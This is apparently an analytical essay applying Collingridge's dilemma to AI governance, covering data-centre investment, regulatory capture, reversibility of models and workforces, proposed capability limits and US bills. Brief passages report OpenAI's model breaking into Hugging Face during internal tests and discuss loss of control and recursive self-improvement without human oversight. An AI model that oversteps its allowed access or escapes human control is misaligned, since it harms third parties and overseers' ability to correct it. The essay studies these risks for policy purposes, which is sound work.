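Companies have built the capacity and are under financial pressure to make it pay. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. There is less evidence that supply is creating the demand. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that the company still had "demand that exceeds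 supply", which would leave it with no idle chips to find uses for.

The AI hedging circle is still mostly a prediction, but Hood's remark does not rule it out. Some of the demand for computing comes from AI developers, whose orders depend on their own forecasts, and the pressure to fill idle capacity would begin only once construction caught up with demand.

Electricity companies may already face this dilemma, because they have to decide what to build before they know how much power data centres will need. In July, Bank of America analysts projected that demand from US data centres would exceed utilities' planned additions by more than 100 gigawatts through 2030, according to *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (Wilden, 2026). Four months later, the concern was that the data centres might not be built. In *Data center slowdown would raise risks for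 utility investments* (Wilden, 2026), the energy analytics firm Orennia estimates that 191 gigawatts of planned data centre capacity faced new risk after the midterm elections, with much of the exposure in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The two figures measure different things, and developers might never have built some of those projects anyway.

In Ohio, households might pay for a mistaken forecast. Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* describes critics who doubt the state's very high forecasts of electricity demand, which depend on ambitious data centre plans and put upward pressure on household bills. The forecasts will look right if the data centres come. If they don't, the utilities will have a strong incentive to find other large users, as in Collingridge's circle.

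Some states are trying to catch overestimates of electricity demand early. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports on special tariffs for very large electricity users, meant to weed out speculative projects. However, American utilities generally earn a regulated return on what they build, so overestimating demand can benefit their shareholders.

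### Callander's race

Steven Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, looks at how an industry's growth affects the politics of controlling it. He describes a race between policymakers and a new interest group. The argument has the parts of a formal model but no equations.

The main players are the AI industry and a policymaker who wants what is best for society but also needs votes. Firms enter the market first. As people use their products, the policymaker learns what harm AI does and which rules would help, but the industry also grows and gains political power. Once the policymaker knows which rule to impose, the industry tries to block it. The policymaker can impose the rule only by learning enough while still strong enough to overcome the industry's opposition.

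Callander assumes that people learn about AI's harms mainly through its use, that they learn faster when the industry grows faster, and that growth gives the industry political power that it will use against regulation. The first two assumptions come from Gans, who compared a case in which society can reverse its adoption of AI with one in which it cannot. In Callander's account, adoption becomes harder to reverse as the industry grows.

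An industry's political influence depends on how many votes it and its suppliers can deliver, whether those votes are in places that matter under the electoral rules, how sympathetic the public is, and how much money it has. A large market therefore does not automatically give an industry political power. As a warning, Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which used the enormous market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

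Politics can also lock in one technical approach. The earliest firms in the market are usually the earliest in politics, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Later firms then have a reason to copy them, because the rules might exclude a company with a different approach. Callander considers this worse than Arthur's kind of lock-in, in which experience at least improves the technology. Only the early firms gain from a standard written to keep rivals out.

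Callander's assumptions, taken strictly, do not imply that slowing the industry would help the policymaker, although the word "race" suggests it. Suppose the policymaker will know enough to regulate when the industry's annual sales reach $300 billion, but will lose the power to do so at $200 billion. The industry wins whether it takes three years or thirty to reach $200 billion. Under these assumptions, the policymaker can win only if people learn more from a given amount of growth, or if the industry gains less influence from it. Slower growth helps if people can also learn in ways that don't depend on growth, such as laboratory research.

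Callander's two remedies fit this reading, since neither requires a smaller industry. One is to give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong enough to influence which agency is chosen, though the industry might later capture the agency. The other is to shape the industry so that its sources of influence do not accumulate in the same firms. For example, regulators could separate the companies with the most money from those with many employees and a popular product.

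He also hopes that firms in a divided industry would reveal more private information to policymakers when lobbying against each other. This is hard to reconcile with another result he cites, from his own work with Li, that policymakers find it harder to get such information from firms in more competitive markets.

The larger problem with this argument is that growth can also strengthen an industry's opponents. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that people who want controls often lose the early political fights and win later. As a technology spreads, its harms become too large to dismiss, and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce them. For example, manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone started to reduce their emissions, but the controls largely caught up.

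That record is only partly reassuring about AI. Most of the successes involved pollutants and other physical flows that scientists already understood, and delay was tolerable only where natural systems did not suddenly collapse. According to the article, risks are harder to manage when they depend on how people and politics respond to a technology, or when the technology is a broad and poorly defined set of capabilities. AI seems to fit both descriptions.

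Even so, the reaction to data centres suggests that Callander leaves out an important effect of growth. An industry that needs this many buildings gains suppliers and money as it grows, but it also gives voters a reason to oppose it, because data centres affect electricity bills and the people who live nearby. Martucci describes a public backlash, and Orennia's estimate of the capacity at risk came after an election.

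### A product, a practice and an industry

People who argue about whether AI is entrenched are often talking about different problems, each of which would need a different remedy. A particular product can become hard to replace, people can become dependent on AI in general, or the industry can become too rich and influential to challenge.

The insurance company, which sends each claim to a developer's model and gets a draft back, could probably switch to another developer's model without much trouble. It would have to adjust its instructions, test the new model on old claims and sign a contract, which might take a few weeks. But giving up AI altogether would mean hiring and training people to do work that its staff no longer know how to do. The AI industry would still have its data centres and lobbyists whichever option the company chose.

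The market figures also suggest that no single product has locked customers in. In the quarter when Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48%. In Arthur's model, every newcomer picks the same technology after lock-in, but these customers chose different ones.

Old habits may also be less secure than they look. Chittum reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and that investors feared AI was taking over the business. The evidence is indirect, because the revenue was still rising and comes from advertising, so it does not show how many people have stopped searching with Google. But if the investors are right, people are giving up one of the oldest online habits for AI.

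Counting the people who use AI is easier than counting those who depend on it. Torreggiani and colleagues cite a Microsoft institute's figure that 17.8% of the world's working-age population uses AI. That includes both someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe and a claims assessor who could not work without one. Measuring dependence at work would require removing the system to see how much the work slowed, whether staff could still do it, and how long they took to recover. Personal use may be different, since someone attached to a companion chatbot might not accept another as a replacement.

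For some problems, AI is not very entrenched if customers can change models in a few weeks. When one model gives dangerous medical advice and others don't, a regulator can ban it, and a hospital can switch to a competitor with little expense or disruption.

Switching suppliers does not prevent effects that all the models share. If assessors lose their skills because software drafts every decision, they will lose them whichever company supplies the software. Easy switching may even make people more dependent on AI in general. An insurer that can choose among five suppliers takes less of a risk in getting rid of its assessors than one that could never leave its supplier, so it is more likely to do it.

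Easy switching also makes it riskier for developers to be cautious. If a company delays a model to study a fault, its customers can move to a rival's model before the study is finished. The resulting pressure to keep up is the narrowing effect of competition that Collingridge described.

Switching from one AI company to another doesn't weaken the industry as a whole either, because the money stays within it. Investors, however, can quickly pull their money out of it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in market value in a single day in October after disappointing results. A government that wanted to restrict AI would have to consider that a strict rule might cause a similar fall and that many of the people who lost money would be voters.

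## The case that the dilemma holds for some AI risks and not others

People who welcome early release and people who fear entrenchment could both be right if the dilemma is severe for some of AI's risks and mild for others. Those who welcome early release tend to talk about fraud and faked recordings, which show up quickly and which banks and voters can learn to resist, while those who fear entrenchment tend to talk about lost skills and an industry's political power, which build up slowly.

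Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, takes this view of technology in general in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, written some years before ChatGPT appeared. He agrees with Collingridge that knowledge and control often conflict, and adds that control takes technical skill, administrators, legal authority and political support. But he thinks knowledge and control both vary from one risk to the next, so a society may know little about a danger and still be well placed to control it. He also thinks decades of environmental and safety regulation refute the most extreme form of the dilemma, which implies that nobody can ever control a technology's harms.

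### Risks that societies have managed well

Collingridge assumed that when a technology is new, people will not understand its harms. Parson replies that a new machine may do harm in a way people already understand. A new kind of engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what burning fuel puts into the air. Regulators often acted late in such cases, as they did with car exhaust, but not because they were ignorant of the harm.

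Nuclear power is a more surprising success, because Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma at its worst. Nobody can fully calculate how a reactor might fail, and severe accidents are too rare for operators to learn much from them. Engineers therefore built several layers of protection into the equipment, procedures and training. A fairly small number of competent organisations run the plants, and people dread accidents so much that hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. Parson cites estimates that the Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will eventually cause about 4,000 deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. He concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of a rare catastrophe, and that radioactive waste and the diversion of material to weapons are still poorly controlled.

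Parson also considers dangers that come from scientific research. When biologists began combining DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, some experts feared that a modified organism could spread catastrophically, others disputed this, and no evidence could settle the matter. But the researchers formed a small community, and governments could influence their work because they funded it. The experiments stopped while experts assessed the risk, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and no disaster followed. Parson hesitates to call this a success because, if nobody could estimate the danger, the assessment may have been a ritual and the scientists may just have been lucky.

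### Risks that have been hard to manage

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in wide use in the 1970s when the chemists Molina and Rowland discovered that chlorine from them could destroy the ozone layer. When a mechanism of harm is newly discovered, the harm is harder both to understand and to control. Scientists have honest doubts about the mechanism at first, companies with a product to protect add more, and governments may need new laws and agencies to deal with it. Parson concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts delay better than a new technology does.

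Other risks depend on how people respond to a technology. Nobody could have predicted just from examining a phone how smartphones would affect road safety or teenagers' social lives. Such risks are also awkward to control, because a rule about phones affects harmless uses along with harmful ones, and a rule about behaviour has to reach millions of people and may intrude on their freedom.

Parson puts artificial intelligence in his last group, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Nobody can define these technologies well, and each name covers many different activities. Legislators who tried to ban cloning wrote rules that researchers easily avoided with their next advances.

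That seems to put AI as a whole among the hard cases. But part of Parson's complaint is that treating "AI" as a single thing obscures how differently its uses can cause harm, and leads to rules that cover too much or too little. His argument is a reason to look at AI's risks one at a time.

### Four AI risks compared

Parson did not do this himself. The table applies his two conditions to four risks that people often discuss under the one name.

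| Risk | What people can know early | What they may learn only later | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty medical advice | How often a model gets wrong the cases that doctors have already solved | Whether patients follow the advice, or skip seeing a doctor because of it | Developers, hospitals and medical regulators |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Whether the company earns more when people use the product longer | Who becomes dependent, how badly, and whether they recover | Developers, parents and legislators |
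| Help with cyberattacks | Which break-ins a model can carry out on test machines | How attackers use it, and whether defenders keep up | Developers, who can limit access, and software makers, who can repair flaws |
| Loss of control over AI systems | Some warning signs in tests, which experts read differently | How serious the danger was, perhaps too late to respond | A few leading developers and the governments that regulate them |

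The dilemma is less severe for faulty medical advice than for some other AI risks. An overdose harms a patient in the same way whether a doctor or a chatbot recommended it, so testers can check a model's answers for known dangers before anyone relies on them. A hospital that buys the system also has staff who can check its advice. The dilemma is worse when people ask a chatbot at home, because nobody else sees the advice or what they do next.

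Emotional dependence on chatbots is more like the smartphone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on both sides, including a study of mental health harms among users of the companion chatbot Replika and another titled "AI Companions Reduce Loneliness". Both effects could be real, in different people or in the same person at different times, and researchers could tell them apart only after long use. A developer could change its chatbot quickly, but a legislature that tried to limit how long adults talk to one would face strong objections about personal freedom.

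People can learn a good deal about the risk of cyberattacks early. Testers can measure what a model is able to break into, and OpenAI had evidence of its next model's hacking ability early enough to pause part of the training. Such tests carry risks too, as OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face showed. Control is harder, because the same skill helps thieves find flaws to exploit and companies find flaws to repair. A developer can restrict access to its model, but this achieves little once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

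Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways people can no longer direct or stop. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called its probability "particularly contested" compared with other AI risks. It also found that researchers had done very little work on "passive" cases, in which the systems do nothing to undermine human control. Loss of control resembles the risk from early DNA experiments, since experts disagree about whether the danger is real and the few laboratories doing the most advanced work could stop. But those biologists had no shareholders or commercial rivals. Parson thinks decisions by public agencies can also influence privately funded researchers, but this seems a weak restraint on AI companies. AI also lacks the broad agreement that supports strict rules for reactors.

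Of the four risks, emotional dependence fits Collingridge's description best, because it is poorly understood early and hard to control later. Cyberattacks are fairly well understood but may be hard to control from the start. A few organisations could act now on loss of control, but they may not get clear evidence of the risk while acting would still help.

### Assumptions about time, knowledge and power

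Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that the dilemma does not fit every case equally well because it rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The first is that a technology moves in a line from the laboratory to the market, with an early stage and a late one, although Collingridge was not very specific about when either occurs. The second is that useful knowledge means factual prediction of a technology's consequences. The third is that control comes from outside, for instance from politicians, much as an engineer adjusts a machine tool without being part of it.

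Liebert and Schmidt doubt that the dilemma fully applies to "technoscience", meaning research that aims at practical uses from the beginning. They argue that people can ask what such research is for before it has any consequences to measure, and that researchers can change its direction themselves without waiting for a law. They do not think this removes the dilemma completely. They also worry that if people took Collingridge's own criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies.

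The assumption about time is clearly weak for AI, since one model can be in use everywhere while its successor is still in training. The assumption about power is also too simple, because developers have paused work without a law requiring it. Asking about purposes is less helpful. The purpose of a companion app is clear before its developer writes any code, but people use a general model for so many things that we can predict little about its effects from its purpose.

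Sometimes the main obstacle is a lack of agreement on goals rather than a lack of knowledge about consequences. *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles* (Schippl, 2024) looks at self-driving vehicles in Germany. Comfortable private ones could draw passengers away from buses and trains, leading to service cuts that drive away still more. Shared ones could make public transport cheaper to run and extend it in the countryside. Planners can already describe both futures. Schippl argues that Germany's main difficulty is that it has not agreed on what kind of transport system it wants, which better forecasts would not settle.

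Facts alone can't settle some disputes about chatbots. Two people could agree on every fact about a widower who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day, including how he sleeps and how often he sees his children, and still disagree about whether the conversations harm him.

### Google Glass and changing values

As people get used to a technology, they may also change their minds about what counts as harm. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, study this as an ethical version of Collingridge's dilemma. Designers work from today's values before anyone knows the technology's social effects, and by the time those effects are known, the technology may have changed those values.

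Kudina and Verbeek read online discussions about Google Glass, glasses with a camera and an internet connection that Google introduced in 2013, to see how people were rethinking privacy. According to *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, Google thought of privacy mainly as the wearer's control over their own data. That didn't help other people in a gym changing room or a cinema, who could not tell whether the glasses were filming them. They had to work out what privacy could mean when they had so little control over information about themselves. Because this happened while the device was still new, researchers could watch a value changing instead of guessing how it might change.

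*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* also uses Google Glass as an example. Introducing such a technology amounts to a social experiment, since many of the uncertainties shrink only once people use it. Kudina and Verbeek's work complicates this, because the standard for judging the experiment may change while it is running.

*An absurdist ethics of AI* applies a version of the dilemma to AI and concludes that existing moral conventions are not enough to judge AI. Researchers could ask teenagers what they expect from a friend before they start using a companion chatbot, and ask again a year later. A change in their answers would be a finding in itself, and a survey taken only at the end would miss it.

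This method can reveal what people are coming to value, but not whether the change is good or how many people the technology will hurt. Early knowledge of the problem with camera glasses did not settle it. According to *Exploring social perceptions of everyday smartglass use in Australia*, Meta's Ray-Ban Stories went on sale across major Australian eyewear chains in 2021, eight years after Google Glass started the argument, and attracted the attention of the country's privacy regulator.

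De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, recommends matching the method of ethical assessment to a technology's maturity. While the technology is mostly a promise, ethicists should examine what people hope and expect from it and who is shaping those expectations. Once it is more concrete, they can assess its consequences in detail. But some consequences are foreseeable very early. De Jong's example is that large quantum computers could undermine current security protocols, a danger that follows from the machines' basic abilities.

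### Harms that follow from how a company makes money

A company's business model is also visible early. The Conversation's *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (2024) accepts that experts are bad at predicting how technologies will develop, but argues that people can generally foresee the harms that arise when a company profits from using AI in ways that conflict with society's interests.

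Its main evidence comes from Amazon. Shoppers learned to trust the top results of Amazon's product search because those were usually the best offers. Amazon later put paid advertisements there, and people kept clicking. On average, the advertised products that people clicked most were 17% more expensive than the best results and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own algorithms. Amazon disputes several of the conclusions, saying that the research overstates limited data and that Amazon clearly labels sponsored results.

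This kind of foresight does not require knowing what the next model can do. A chatbot company that earns its money from advertising has a reason to keep people talking, whichever model it uses. That reason is weaker if the company charges a flat monthly fee, though it still wants customers to renew.

Incentives suggest which direction a company will take, but not how far it will go or how much harm will result. The Amazon research measured a change that had already happened, so it does not show that anyone could have predicted its timing. Some harms also profit nobody. A company that sells medical software gains nothing from wrong diagnoses, so its business model would be little help in predicting them.

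Foreseeing a harm may also not be enough to prevent it. Grey and Segerie recount that Meta's internal research found that Instagram was seriously harming teenagers' mental health. The company kept designing features it knew to be addictive and publicly denied the evidence. Meta could have changed the product but had a financial reason not to. Regulators might have acted, but they did not have the research. The Conversation's proposed remedy, requiring companies to disclose how they make money from their algorithms, would help more with regulators' lack of information than with companies' financial incentives.

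### When control comes too late

Parson grouped his cases after he knew how they had turned out, but anyone who puts a new AI risk in an easy group is making a prediction, which may be wrong. He also says the groups overlap and do not cover everything. Before Molina and Rowland's discovery, anyone using his scheme would probably have put CFCs among the well-understood materials. Faulty medical advice from AI might be misclassified in the same way. It resembles the mistakes doctors already make, but thousands of hospitals using the same model could all make the same mistake in the same week, which individual doctors do not do.

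The risks are also hard to separate in practice. The model that helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers may be the same one the hospital's doctors use. A regulator who withdraws the model to prevent such attacks also takes it away from the doctors, unless the developer can block only the criminal use.

Parson's optimism about late control also depends on nature being "sufficiently forgiving" while regulation catches up. Some AI harms probably meet this condition, at least for society as a whole. A hospital can withdraw a bad system to protect future patients, although it cannot undo the harm to earlier ones. Software makers can repair a flaw after an attack. It is less clear whether people recover from years of emotional dependence on AI.

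A serious loss of control over AI might be irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, which widens whenever the systems' abilities grow faster than that capacity. Control can still be adequate while the gap widens, provided people and institutions can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention still works. The paper adds that this can become difficult even with AI that does not surpass humans at everything, if enough people use it or if it is connected to important decisions.

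The *International AI Safety Report* warned that if this danger is real, preparing for it will take a lot of technical work and new capacity to evaluate and govern AI, and that waiting for clear evidence might not leave enough time. Parson would have governments act on risks like this before they know exactly which controls they need, provided they can tighten, loosen or replace the controls as they learn.

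## The case for keeping AI easy to correct

Parson's condition is that governments should be able to revise their controls as they learn. This is close to Collingridge's answer to his dilemma, which was to favour decisions that people can easily correct. Applied to AI, that answer favours early release in some cases and early restriction in others, depending on which would be easier to reverse. A developer can withdraw a chatbot update in an afternoon, but people in a profession who have forgotten how to work without AI may need years to relearn.

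### Popper, Lindblom and trial and error

Popper saw science as a search for errors, and Collingridge wanted decisions to work the same way. He rejected what he called the justificationist model, in which a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it. Genus and Stirling explain that this standard pressures people to hide what they don't know. In Collingridge's view, a minister who approves a technology that turns out badly may have done nothing wrong, but is at fault for not looking for problems or for leaving no way to respond to them.

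Scientists can drop a refuted hypothesis more easily than people can drop a technology they have organised their work around. Collingridge's remedies are meant to make technologies easier to drop.

Collingridge's other main influence was Charles Lindblom, who described policymaking as "muddling through". Lindblom thought policymakers should make fairly small changes to what already exists, and that the people likely to be affected should take part and keep adjusting to one another. He expected this to prevent the worst mistakes of central planning, because the people affected may immediately notice problems that the planners missed, as tenants may with the design of a tower block.

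Collingridge concluded from this that societies should avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps. He also wanted people to keep scrutinising a technology long after adopting it, even if that sometimes meant reversing a deep commitment. Genus and Stirling think his views also count against subsidies and tax breaks for a government's favourite technology, since these narrow the alternatives.

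### Which parts of AI people could take back

Collingridge's measures give very different results for different layers of AI.

| Layer | Noticing a mistake | Correcting it | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model version on the developer's servers | Often quick, because the developer can monitor use | Restore the previous version | Hours or days |
| A product built on the model | Slower, through complaints and changes in users' behaviour | Redesign the product or change the model | Weeks or months |
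| An open-weight release | Slow, because people run their copies privately | Publish a better version and defend against misuse of the old one | Possibly never complete |
| A data centre | Quick if it stands idle, slow if cheap computing creates its own demand | Run something else on the chips, or write off the investment | Days to change the model, years to replace the building |
| A workforce trained around AI | Slow, because people miss the old skill only when the AI fails | Retrain staff, if anyone can still teach them | Years |

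The model version is the easiest to correct because one organisation controls it and its predecessor still works. Going back becomes harder as customers adjust to the new version. A hospital that has redesigned its night shifts around a new model's abilities can't easily return to a weaker one, even if the developer can restore it in an hour. Products also become harder to correct as people adjust to them, especially products that people become attached to.

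Open-weight releases are a difficult case for Collingridge's indicators of scale. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Such a release scores well on the indicators because it allows many small operators and avoids dependence on a single supplier. A clinic can keep its copy even if the developer goes bankrupt or makes the next version worse. But publication is almost impossible to undo, so the release that preserves the clinic's options also removes the developer's and the regulator's. Collingridge drew his indicators from technologies such as power stations, where the owner of a small unit can switch it off, whereas neither the developer nor the regulator can switch off copies of a model on other people's computers.

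Data centres have nearly all of Collingridge's warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct, although their chips can run a different model. Genus and Stirling note that he distinguished corrigibility from controllability, which is how well society can steer a technology's overall direction. Data centres are expensive to undo, but they have an advantage in controllability that his warning signs don't capture, because inspectors can find a few enormous buildings.

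The workforce may be the second worst of the five, after the open-weight release, and it shows a weakness in Lindblom's small steps. An insurer that replaces its claims assessors with AI one at a time could reverse each decision the following week. But after five years it has nobody left who can assess a claim, even though nobody chose that outcome.

### Rules that can tighten or loosen

If governments can't safely wait for better knowledge, they will sometimes have to impose controls that prove too strict. Parson accepts this in *Social Control of Technological Risks* and would consider early restrictions on particular uses and even on research. He would also let risk assessors be more speculative, asking how people might want to use a new capability, as long as the assessors are explicit about their uncertainty.

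Parson's example is gene editing. Basic kits already sold for about $200, and enthusiasts expected thousands of hobbyists to design microbes at home. Parson thinks that once a capability has spread that far, the only broad choices are to intervene earlier in research and innovation or to hope for the best. Open-weight AI presents much the same choice.

Parson keeps the rule reversible, but loosening a rule is probably easier than tightening it. He cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish people can safely catch. Political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, so people catch too many. An adjustable AI rule would face similar pressure at every review, because the companies that would gain from a looser rule know they would gain. A legislature could partly offset this by making each relaxation expire unless the regulator renews it.

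The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but it adds that rules, like technologies, can become entrenched. Companies hire compliance staff and design products around a rule, and auditors make a living from it. Making rules adjustable reduces the danger of acting too early, but it does less about the danger of waiting unless somebody is willing to act on incomplete evidence.

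Existing AI rules vary in how easily governments can change them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* compares several. The US standards agency calls its voluntary risk framework a "living document" and reviews it regularly. The European Union's AI Act is hard to amend, though it includes ways to update certain provisions. The 2023 US executive order on AI was easy to change, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation had more to do with the change of government than with anything learned about the order, so rules that are easy to change don't necessarily change in response to evidence.

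None of these frameworks specifies what information should prompt a change. According to the paper, this may be for the best, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything that happens in a complex system. That seems right, but without specified criteria, a reluctant government can say indefinitely that the evidence isn't good enough yet.

The paper's case for acting early is that failures can multiply when AI systems connect to one another and to things like power grids, while the cost of a precaution usually just adds up. Suppose interim tests suggest a dangerous flaw, and final results are six months away. Extra safeguards cost $1 million a month and would hold the damage at its present $1 million. Without them, if the flaw is real, the damage doubles every month and reaches $64 million. Safeguards costing $6 million then prevent $63 million of further damage, so they are worthwhile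 if the flaw has more than about a one in ten chance of being real. If the damage grew by only $1 million a month, waiting would add $6 million at most, and acting early would never save money.

When a regulator acts this early, the harm is still small enough to contain, and the regulator can still remove the safeguards if the final results are reassuring. The paper adds that intervention has to work at scale. If thousands of firms use the same flawed trading tool, inspectors can't check each one by hand, and automated oversight may be necessary despite its own faults.

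### Limits on capability

OpenAI's leaders have proposed applying similar reasoning to AI development. In November 2026, Pachocki suggested "common limits" that developers would not cross until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wanted perplexity as the shared measure.

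Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

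Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He didn't know what they would be, and thought developers might not be testing for them. This is close to what Collingridge called deciding under ignorance. Pachocki cannot list the possible harms, so he proposes stopping when a measurable property of the system reaches a set level. The complexity paper gives this proposal some support, since loss falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. Developers may therefore be able to use loss to estimate roughly when unexpected abilities will appear, but not which ones.

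Altman and Brockman's statement a week later adopted the idea of evolving limits. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI that was vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable.

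A lab that stops at a limit can reverse that decision next year, having lost time and perhaps customers, but a lab that builds something people can't control may be unable to undo it. Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter on learning and technology, dismissed OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh if an outsider decides when the safeguards are good enough, but about right if each lab decides for itself.

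Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He was mainly concerned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might go ahead without human oversight. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable, labs could easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

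The last objection is that a limit on loss wouldn't cover all of a model's training. Loss is measured after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later, so a lab that had reached the limit could use it to keep making its model better at writing code or breaking into computers without changing the measured loss. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August because of its next model's hacking ability, so a limit on loss alone would leave out the stage that had worried the company. Pachocki did say that the limits should use other measurements as well.

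Davidmanheim raises a more technical problem. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.4. If one treats the word as one token and the other as two, their losses per token are 1.4 and 0.7, and only the second model seems near Pachocki's window. Labs could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but they would have to agree on the fix, and each would know which measure favored it.

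### Three bills in Congress

Three bills introduced in the US Congress would give such decisions to the government, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Collingridge would probably have liked that, because if the federal rules turn out to be too weak, some states will already be using an alternative.

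Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It mainly keeps the rules themselves easy to reverse, since there would be few fixed standards to undo. But a company could follow the law and still do something people later regret.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Someone outside the company would therefore examine the model while its release could still be stopped. This matters most for open weights, because nobody can reverse their release. Requiring approval for release does less to prevent harm during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests.

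The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest of the three bills. It is the only one that tries to keep the pace of development reversible. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability can't undo the harm, but it gives developers a reason to find mistakes early. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to development, and require companies to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

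Its weakness is that most measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. In the meantime, the government could stop a model without having settled what the developer must show before restarting it.

A weak law may also be hard to correct in practice. In October, Hashim (2026) criticised a leaked draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. He thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood and could forestall stronger regulation later. Congress can amend any statute, but members who have just passed an AI law may feel they have dealt with AI. Even a weak law, though, can create an office whose staff learn on the job and ask for more powers. Hashim's worry is plausible, but it depends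 on whether the law leaves anyone able to notice that it is failing.

### The price of staying flexible

Croy doubts that "keep your options open" means much if taken literally. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number remaining is always practically infinite. An insurer that gives up its assessors can no longer handle claims by hand, but it may now be able to handle ten times as many. People want to keep the desirable options, and they need some foresight to identify them. If planners were completely ignorant, Croy argues, they would have no reason to prefer the path that is easier to correct and might as well choose at random.

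That goes too far, because someone who has no idea how a decision will go wrong still has a reason to prefer one that can be undone, if it costs about the same. Croy's objection has more force when flexibility is expensive. Suppose the insurer keeps ten assessors working without the software, at an extra cost of $800,000 a year, or $8 million over a decade. If it had to abandon the software, having that team would save it $20 million in rebuilding. The team is worth keeping if the chance of abandoning the software within ten years is above 40%, but Collingridge's principles don't provide an estimate of that chance.

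Croy's own, more modest recommendation is that some of the alternatives under development should always be corrigible, even if others are not. For AI, a country might need only a few hospitals to preserve the ability to read scans without software, as long as they could teach the rest. This costs far less than preserving it in every hospital, but the hospitals that volunteer would still need funding.

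Competition makes it harder to keep AI correctable. Croy lists the rush to be first to market among the cases in which a less flexible approach may be reasonable, and for a single company he may be right. A lab that pauses bears most of the disadvantage, while its rivals share the benefit of a safer world. Shared limits and federal laws are meant to remove that disadvantage, but they work only on those they cover. OpenAI itself says in its statement that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their security, which gives some of them a reason not to wait.

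### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Trial and error is a good method only if people survive the errors. When a step could be a permanent mistake, Collingridge's advice amounts to not taking it. That advice is clear enough for publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but less clear when no single step is decisive, as with the insurer's assessors. People might also lose control of AI gradually, through many decisions that each seemed reversible.

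Not acting can also be irreversible. If a patient dies while a useful diagnostic system waits for approval, releasing it later can't help them. Genus and Stirling raise a related difficulty about climate change, which seems to require urgent, sweeping changes that small steps may not deliver. They suggest that small steps can add up to radical change, but concede that the tension remains. AI could require similar urgency if attackers gain new abilities faster than banks and hospitals can improve their defences.

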